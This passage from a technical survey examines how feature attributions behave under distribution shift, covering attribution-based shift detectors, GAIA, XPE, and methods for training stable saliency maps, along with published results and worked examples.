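| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Distribution of each input column | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Only the detector and the distance between old and new predictions did well in every column, and their results hardly differ. These correlations also don't measure how small a shift each test can detect, since a score that rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.501 would have a correlation of 1.

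### What attributions add to inputs and predictions

For a linear model, the answer is almost nothing. Its interventional SHAP values are $A_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so with a fixed background and no zero weights, one can recover every input exactly:

$$x_i = \mu_i + \frac{A_i}{w_i}$$

A logistic regression with coefficient $\beta_i$ on $A_i$ gives the same scores as one with coefficient $\beta_i w_i$ on $x_i$, up to a constant. The weights only rescale the columns, so the two regressions reach the same AUC when large coefficients are not penalised. With a penalty, columns with tiny weights have little effect on the detector.

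Exact attributions with a fixed background are a function of the inputs, and the prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a constant. With unlimited data and an ideal classifier, a test on inputs would therefore detect every shift that a test on attributions detects, and a test on attributions would detect every shift in the predictions. Attributions can only help by leaving out irrelevant changes or by making relevant ones easier to find.

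The clearest example of an input shift that leaves attributions unchanged is a shift in a feature the model doesn't use. Mougan and colleagues consider a model $f(x) = x_1$ that ignores a second, independent column. If the second column shifts, a test on the inputs detects it, but the column's attribution stays at zero and the model works as well as before. Attributions and predictions also stay the same when a feature's values change only beyond a tree's last threshold for that feature.

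In the artificial data, a non-linear model can make a shift easier to find. The correct output was $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, and in the training data the columns were independent with mean zero. For a model that has learned this function exactly, the interventional SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2 / 2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation rises to $r$, the average of this value rises from 0 to $r/2$, although the distribution of each column stays the same. A logistic regression can easily detect this change in the average SHAP value, but it can't detect the change in correlation from the columns themselves, because their averages stay the same.

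That explains the 0.18 for the classifier on inputs, which was a logistic regression. A classifier that can combine columns, such as boosted trees, would probably have done much better. Tests on predictions did so well because the average prediction rises by $r$.

Mougan and colleagues also argue that a new correlation changes the attributions of a linear model $ax_1 + bx_2$. This is true only of conditional Shapley values that one recomputes with the new data. For columns with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the value of $x_1$ is then

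$$A_1 = a x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b x_1 - a x_2)$$

whereas the interventional value stays at $a x_1$. But conditional values can give credit to unused columns, such as body mass index in the study by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. No single version of SHAP therefore delivers both advantages in general: the linear example needs conditional values, and ignoring every unused column needs interventional ones.

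### GAIA and single unfamiliar images

The Explanation Shift detector needs a batch of new inputs, but a hospital may want to know whether a single X-ray is too unfamiliar for its classifier. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) looks for abnormal gradients inside the network, on the premise that predictions about images of unknown classes are hard to attribute.

They propose two scores. GAIA-Z counts gradients that are not exactly zero, because unfamiliar images produced far fewer zeros. For feature map $k$ with $Z$ positions, the share is

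$$\epsilon_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\Big|\Big\{(u,v) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

and the score of the image is $\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$ over the feature maps of the chosen layers. GAIA-A instead uses the size of the average gradient in each feature map, which is the weight that Grad-CAM would give it. It combines the outputs for all classes and divides by the square root of the average gradient at the last layer. Neither score needs training data.

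The usual measure of success is the share of unfamiliar images that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and guessing would give 95%. The first three rows below come from *GAIA*, and the last from a later comparison by Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*:

| Familiar images and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
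| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% (ASH) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% (ASH) |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained BiT-M | 78.7% | 69.8% | 23.1% (Kernel PCA) |

In 2023, GAIA did much better than other methods on small photographs, but it was already behind on ImageNet. It does badly on the pretrained network, which learned from a large general collection before training on CIFAR-100. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that such general-purpose features suppress the irregularities GAIA uses to detect unfamiliar images. GAIA-type methods came closer to the best ones on networks trained from scratch. Kernel PCA and GradPCA, which Seleznova and colleagues developed (27.9% in the last row), instead measure how far an image's features or gradients lie outside the region that familiar images occupy, so they need training data.

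Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin-lesion classifiers. On photographs with a colour chart beside the lesion, GAIA-A had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance, while methods that compare internal features with those of the training images reached up to 0.97.

An experiment in *GAIA* casts some doubt on the link to explanations. When the method used only the output for the predicted class, which is what an attribution normally explains, it missed 71.0% of unfamiliar images on ImageNet, compared with 37.4% for the full GAIA-A. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the other classes and from how the method combines gradients, with less of it in the map a person would see.

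### False alarms and missed failures

Attributions can change a lot without any loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ that matches the true function, apart from noise. In the training data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two columns swap ranges. The accuracy and the distribution of predictions stay the same, but the SHAP values of $x_1$, computed with the old background, move from the range [−0.5, 0.5] to [0.5, 1.5]. The detector would reach an AUC of 1. They correctly present this as a shift that tests on predictions miss, but someone who wants to know whether the model still works would call it a false alarm.

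Whether the alarm sounds at all depends on the background data. If one recomputes the SHAP values with the new data as background, they lie between −0.5 and 0.5 both times, and the AUC falls to 0.5. (An example in the paper's appendix overlooks this. It subtracts the old mean from the old inputs and the new mean from the new ones, then concludes that the attributions differ, although their distributions are identical.)

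The opposite error, a missed shift, is more serious. Pure concept drift doesn't change the inputs, so the attributions of a fixed model can't change either. If a recession makes the same applicants twice as likely to default, the detector raises no alarm. Noise in the inputs can also go undetected. In the example that explained why TreeSHAP rankings can stay stable on noisy data, noise lowered a tree's accuracy to 75%. Half of its SHAP values are 1 and half are −1 both before and after the noise is added, so even a test on their full distribution detects no change. A test on the inputs would detect that their standard deviation has grown by 41%.

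Even a real change in attributions doesn't show whether the model's decisions got worse. In the cross-hospital study of chest X-rays, the maps changed between hospitals, but measuring how much they concentrated on the chest barely helped to find wrong flags. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) said in an early version of *Explanation Shift* that changes in attributions could be a better indicator of lost performance than changes in inputs or predictions. The 2025 version drops this claim and states that the method can't predict a loss of performance.

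Tests on inputs and predictions have the same limitation. Mougan and colleagues note that others have proved nobody can reliably estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels or assumptions about the shift. An alarm from any of these tests is best treated as a reason to collect some labels. Attributions have the advantage that they can suggest which feature to check first, such as the place-of-birth column in the Puerto Rico data.

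### Attributing the expected loss of performance

Decker and colleagues accept that an assumption is necessary and choose one that suits faulty equipment: the shift alters the inputs but not their correct labels. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), works as follows:

1. Match each new input $x'$ with an old, labelled input $x$, so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. (This is an optimal transport problem.)
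2. Give $x'$ the label $\hat{y}$ of its partner.
3. For a set of features $T$, build a hybrid that takes the features in $T$ from $x'$ and the rest from $x$. Compute the model's loss on it:

$$v(T) = L\big(f(x'_T, x_{\text{rest}}),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

4. Compute Shapley values from $v$. They add up to the expected change in loss, and each shows how much the shift in one feature contributed.

In the income model $f_4(x) = 5x_1 - 4x_2$, suppose an old applicant at $(1, 1)$ has a correct output of 1, and the matching new applicant is at $(1, 0)$ because the tax office's figure has dropped to average. The squared error rises from 0 to $(5 - 1)^2 = 16$, and XPE assigns all 16 to confirmed income. The interventional SHAP values at $(1, 0)$ are $(5, 0)$, which give confirmed income no credit. If the tax office's figure was missing and the software filled in the average, XPE's attribution is correct.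 If the new applicant lied about their income, the old label is wrong for them, and so is the estimate based on it.

Decker and colleagues prove a bound on this error. If the label probabilities of matched inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) and the loss is never larger than 1, then the estimated average loss is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover their image experiments, because these use cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

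In those experiments, they corrupted images and then restored random groups of pixels. A good method should give high scores to the groups whose restoration reduces the loss most. They compared XPE with the absolute difference between the SHAP values of matched images, which is close to what attribution monitoring measures, and with the SHAP values of only those pixels whose distribution had shifted. These are the correlations with the true change in loss for a pneumonia classifier:

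| Corruption | XPE | Difference in SHAP values | SHAP values of shifted pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.38 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Fog | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Impulse noise | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Zigzag line | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The near-zero correlations are good evidence that a change in a pixel's attribution doesn't show how much harm its corruption did. The comparison favours XPE, though, because XPE computes losses on hybrids much like the ones in the test. The absolute difference also doesn't distinguish changes that hurt the model from changes that help it. In a second test, the team removed the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked highest and retrained the classifier. This left 20% of the harm from the corruption on pictures of clothes and 96% on the X-rays.

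XPE also did well on speech. Decker and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits using only male voices, then tested it on groups with rising shares of women. The share of XPE's scores in the frequency bands that distinguish male from female voices grew with the share of women, while the two SHAP-based scores hardly changed.

The results for tabular data are much weaker. On four datasets, the team deleted a quarter of the values in one column, replaced them with the column's average and measured how well the column's score correlated with the true change in loss for each row. With two models per dataset, XPE's correlation was 0.43 in one case and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the other seven. It beat the difference in SHAP values every time, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in loss. A low score for a column is therefore weak evidence that its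 missing values did no harm.

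## Methods meant to keep attributions reliable under shift

Monitoring can warn a hospital that attributions have changed, but it doesn't improve them. Some methods try to improve them by training the network differently, such as Counterfactual Training and penalties based on expert masks. Others, such as conditional Shapley values, compute the explanation differently. Researchers call many of these methods robust, which can mean that they withstand changes too small to see, artificial blur and noise, or data from another place. Withstanding tiny changes is weak evidence that a method will work at a new hospital, where every pixel may look different.

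### Training for steady attributions

An attacker can often change an image invisibly so that the prediction stays the same but the saliency map marks different pixels. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to resist this by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \big\lVert \text{IG}(x, x') \big\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $\text{IG}(x, x')$ contains each pixel's share of the change in the loss $L$ between $x$ and a nearby image $x'$, computed with Integrated Gradients. The norm is the sum of these shares' absolute values. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the nearby version of each image with the highest loss, limits only the sum of the shares themselves. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is 0 but the norm is 10, so the new penalty also discourages changes that cancel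 out.

On photographs of flowers, an attack on an ordinary network left only 8% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution scores in the top 1,000. The figure was 56% with adversarial training and 65% with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.8% to 85.3%.

The effect of adversarial training alone varies a lot between datasets. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, report that it kept 81% of the top pixels on the same flower collection, but lowered the overlap from 60% to 40% on photographs of house numbers. Their own method trains the gradient map to resemble the image, so two nearly identical images have nearly identical gradient maps. This raised the overlap from 40% to 93% on CIFAR-10, but only from 60% to 61% on house numbers. Because the training directly rewards maps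 that trace the object, such maps are also weaker evidence that the labels taught the network to use the object.

People who see only the top few features care mainly about the ranking. If the scores of two features change from (0.50, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.50), the distance is only 0.07, but a different feature comes first. A change to (1.00, 0.45) is seven times as large and leaves the order intact. In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore proposed a penalty on the ranking itself, called R2ET:

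$$L - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} (A_i - A_j) + \lambda_2 \lVert H \rVert$$

The first sum rewards large gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the last term discourages gradients that change quickly. Both terms make the order of the scores harder to flip. For example, if the gap between two scores is 0.2 and shrinks by at most 4 per unit of change in the input, their order can't flip until the input has moved by 0.05. R2ET needs two extra backward passes per training step, while adversarial training often takes 40 search steps to find each altered input.

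The results in an earlier version of the work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), are uneven. Under attack, R2ET raised the overlap of the top features from 59% to 86% on handwritten digits but lowered it from 83% to 80% on records of bank customers. R2ET without the curvature term reached 100% on the bank records. On COMPAS, replacing the network's ReLU units with a smooth function gave 99.5%, compared with 95.3% for the best version of R2ET.

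These results all concern small adversarial changes that left the prediction the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues also derive a version of their penalty for whole distributions, but it covers only distributions reachable by moving the inputs a short distance on average.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made maps steadier by one measure and less steady by another. They start from a network with a single unit, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $h'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so

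$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \max |h''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Large weights and sharp bends in $h$ allow the map to change quickly. To reduce such bends in a real network, one method blurs the feature maps $F$ of an early layer with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights $W$, and adds the result to the original maps, giving $F + W G_\sigma(F)$. This was combined with adversarial training.

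After noise that left the prediction unchanged, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks had a higher SSIM with the originals than those of ordinary networks, and smoothing raised it further, especially at moderate to high noise levels. The other measure, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Lower is better, so the table calls it instability:

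| Images | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: with smoothing | Instability: ordinary | Instability: adversarial | Instability: with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make maps fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. But the score divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can also rise because the output has become steadier. If noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, the score is 0.10. If it changes a robust network's map by 15% and its logits by 1, the score is 0.15, although both the map and the output are steadier. The improvement in SSIM suggests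 that steadier outputs account for at least part of the apparent trade-off.

Smoothing offset most of the increase in instability on two datasets but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and instability stayed slightly above that of ordinary training on all three. The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern, since the smoothed network misclassified a third of the images in ImageNette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes. The team evaluated the maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, and measured their SSIM only under noise that did not change the prediction.

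They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5:

| Training | The map gives enough information | I trust the classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. These ratings measure plausibility. They had more trust in the two networks that were about ten points less accurate on these datasets, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do.

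### Whether steadier maps hide real changes

If a new scanner leads a network to rely on the side marker instead of the lung, a method that keeps the map steady could hide the change. Noise in the map can also hide it. Chen, Wu and colleagues concede that a robust attribution need not be correct, but argue that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle.

I think a method that stabilizes attributions can either reveal or hide a real change in what a network relies on, depending on how much it reduces that change compared with the noise. Say the side marker on an X-ray (the "L" or "R") normally gets 10% of the total attribution, and 20% once the network relies on it. If the marker's share varies by 10 percentage points between nearly identical X-rays, a single map can't reveal the change. If a method cuts this variation to 2 points and leaves the real change at 10, the change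 is obvious. But if the method also cuts the real change to 1 point, the change is hidden again, even though the map looks reliable. A stability score measures only the variation, so it can't distinguish the last two cases. Telling them apart also requires testing the method on a network that is known to have started relying on the marker.

It also matters whether one smooths the network or only the explanation. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps from one corner of the X-ray to the other. Consider a smooth version of this function:

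$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{10} \ln\big(e^{10x_1} + e^{10x_2}\big)$$

The smooth function's gradient at $(0.51, 0.50)$ is about $(0.52, 0.48)$, and it hardly changes when the two values swap. This gradient is faithful to the smooth function, which responds to both corners, but it misstates the original function's slope. Retraining a network can therefore make its gradients steady and faithful, but it also changes the function the network computes.

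Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that a map can stay steady while consistently highlighting the wrong region. So besides penalizing a network when its Grad-CAM map changes under attack, they penalize it when the map differs from a mask of the region that should matter. On eight datasets with changes of domain or misleading clues, they report higher accuracy than competing methods on both familiar and unfamiliar data, with 16% more training time. These results are stronger evidence of better predictions under shift than of faithful maps, because a network might satisfy both penalties on its coarse Grad-CAM grid while still using other parts of the image.

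### PRoFILE and its loss estimator

Changing the explainer doesn't have to change the network's predictions, although the first method here needs access to training. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, score a feature by how much hiding it would increase the network's loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label, so they train a second network $G$ to estimate it from the first network's internal activations. Their method, PRoFILE, gives feature $i$ the score

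$$A_i = G(x_{\setminus i}) - G(x)$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that feature. Only the order of the scores matters for a ranking, so one version of the training penalises $G$ when it puts two examples in the wrong order of loss. $G$ needs no retraining for new data, but the two networks learn together, so the method doesn't suit a network that is already in use.

To test PRoFILE, the team hid the top-ranked features and measured how far the log-odds of the prediction, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell. If the predicted probability drops from 95% to 50%, for example, the log-odds fall by 2.9. PRoFILE did better than LIME, SHAP and CXPlain, which trains a separate network to predict attributions, on artificial data with changed correlations or variances. It also did better than the competing methods on CIFAR-10 images with most kinds of corruption, and about as well as them on images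 with glass blur. For a natural shift, from one collection of handwritten digits to another, the team showed loss estimates and individual maps but no log-odds scores.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to hide each feature in turn and record how much the network's log-odds fall. This method needs no estimator and is closer to what the test measures. If it did as well as PRoFILE, the loss estimator would add little to the ranking.

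### ROPE and the worst case over a set of shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues deal with explanations that name the wrong one of two correlated columns. Their method, ROPE, looks for a simple model $g$ that still matches the original model $f$ after the least favourable change $\delta$:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(g(x + \delta),\, f(x + \delta)\big)\Big]$$

The set $\Delta$ limits the change in each column and the total change over all columns. If $f$ uses only $x_2$ and $g$ only $x_1$, changing $x_2$ alone can flip the answer of $f$ but not that of $g$, so the wrong explanation $g$ has a large worst-case error even if the columns always match in the data. For numerical outputs, they prove that if this worst-case error averages at most $\epsilon$, then the effects on $f$ and $g$ of changing one column within the limit differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.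 This is because each effect is a difference between two outputs, and $g$ is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average for each.

ROPE has a test under real shift, on the same bail, school and health records that exposed the weakness of reusing LIME and SHAP explanations. These are the shares of the neural network's decisions that each explanation predicted correctly, with one small model for each of several groups of similar people:

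| Records | LIME: new place | ROPE, linear: original | ROPE, linear: new place | ROPE, rules: original | ROPE, rules: new place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bail | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Schools | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Health | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On the bail records, LIME and linear ROPE both predicted 79% of decisions in the original state, so ROPE's ten-point lead in the new state is good evidence for it. Part of that lead may come from ROPE fitting each linear model to a group of people, whereas LIME fits each one around a single person. Fitting ordinary linear models to the same groups would show how much the worst-case term adds.

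Relative falls alone would be misleading here, because a version of ROPE with a single linear model showed no fall between school districts but predicted only 57% of decisions in each.

In another test, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a logistic regression model, so the true weights were known. They trained the model on the original bail data and built the explanations from the other state's data. The distance between the explanation's weights and the true ones was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE.

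Like interventional Shapley values, ROPE runs the model on feature values that may never occur together. This is appropriate for predicting what the model will do once the features no longer vary together. However, the guarantee covers only the changes in the set $\Delta$, which someone has to choose before seeing the shift.

### Region selection with weight noise

Gupta and colleagues propose a remedy for the poor scores they found on unfamiliar birds and objects. It adds a confidence term to the existing region-selection method and works as follows:

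1. Divide the image into regions and make candidate pieces that each show some of the regions.
2. Add random noise to the network's weights. The noise is proportional to the spread of the weights in each layer, and stronger for inputs whose internal features are far from the training average.
3. Run the noisy network on each candidate, and record for each layer the size of the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's activations. Repeat this several times and average the results into a list of numbers $d$.
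4. Measure how unusual $d$ is compared with the lists for training images, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$s = \sqrt{(d - \mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (d - \mu)}$$

5. Rescale $s$ to run from 0 to 1 within the batch, and use one minus the result as the candidate's confidence.
6. Start with an empty selection and repeatedly add the candidate that most improves the objective, which combines confidence with the existing terms for relevance and redundancy.

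With only one layer, $s$ is roughly the distance from the training average in standard deviations. If the gradient size averages 2 on training images with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image with a gradient size of 4 has $s = 4$.

Two arguments for this design are weaker than they look. Gupta and colleagues say it penalises regions whose gradients fluctuate between noisy runs, but averaging over the runs removes most information about those fluctuations. They also cite a theorem that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible objective value. The theorem requires that adding a candidate never lowers the objective and that its benefit shrinks as the selection grows. They assert both properties, but a neural network's confidence can easily fall when more of an image becomes visible.

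For the bird classifier with SLICO regions, the results are modest but consistent:

| Test images | Insertion: existing method | Insertion: new method | Deletion: existing method | Deletion: new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, non-animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| CUB, transformed | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

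Both methods explain the same network on the same images, so differences in the network's confidence can't account for the gains. The NABirds test uses a real change of source, so it is better evidence than a test with artificial noise. But the new method hardly closes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, because it also improves scores on the familiar images from CUB. The gap in insertion scores shrinks by 10% for NABirds, 6% for CIFAR-100 and not at all for the transformed birds.

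In object detection, insertion improved in all eight comparisons, but deletion got worse in seven. With SLICO regions, the scores were:

| Test images | Insertion: existing method | Insertion: new method | Deletion: existing method | Deletion: new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 0.351 | 0.373 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.105 |
| iNaturalist | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.035 | 0.058 |
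| COCO, transformed | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

On CIFAR-100, insertion rose by 45% while deletion nearly quadrupled. The ratio of insertion to deletion therefore fell from 3.1 to 1.2, close to what a random ranking would give. Perhaps the new method finds regions that are enough for a detection by themselves but leaves similar evidence elsewhere in the image. On the transformed images, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 3.4, so the method probably improved the ranking there.

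### Attaching uncertainty or withholding the map

Gupta and colleagues use uncertainty to choose regions, but the finished map doesn't show how uncertain it is. CXPlain estimates the uncertainty of its attributions by training several explanation networks and measuring how much they disagree. Thiagarajan and colleagues note that CXPlain's developers didn't study how consistent the explanations are under distribution shift.

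An error bar can also measure a different uncertainty from the one a reader cares about, so the reader needs to know which kind it describes. Suppose a lender trains the three income models with $c = -\tfrac12$, 0 and 4. For an ordinary applicant at $(1, 1)$, the interventional value of declared income is 0.5, 1 or 5, depending on the model. This wide spread correctly shows that the training data don't settle how the model should use the two columns. But if the lender uses the third model, the value is exactly 5, with no uncertainty about faithfulness. Running a sampling version of SHAP several times on that model would measure only the error from random sampling.

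A simpler option is to withhold the map when an input is too unfamiliar. PRoFILE's loss estimates might serve as a trigger, since their average rose steadily with the severity of five kinds of corruption, but an average over 500 images doesn't show how well the estimates separate individual images. Gupta and colleagues' confidence score wouldn't work in its current form, because they rescale it within each batch. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 become confidences of 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do distances of 20, 30 and 40. Some piece of the image would therefore get full confidence even if the image were unfamiliar, such as one of a sweet pepper. The distance before rescaling would be a better trigger.

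A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar X-rays, for example, also hides the maps for the other 5%, and many of those maps may be good. Withholding only the map leaves the doctor with a prediction that may be just as unreliable, so the software should flag the prediction as well. An engineer investigating the failure should still be able to see the map.
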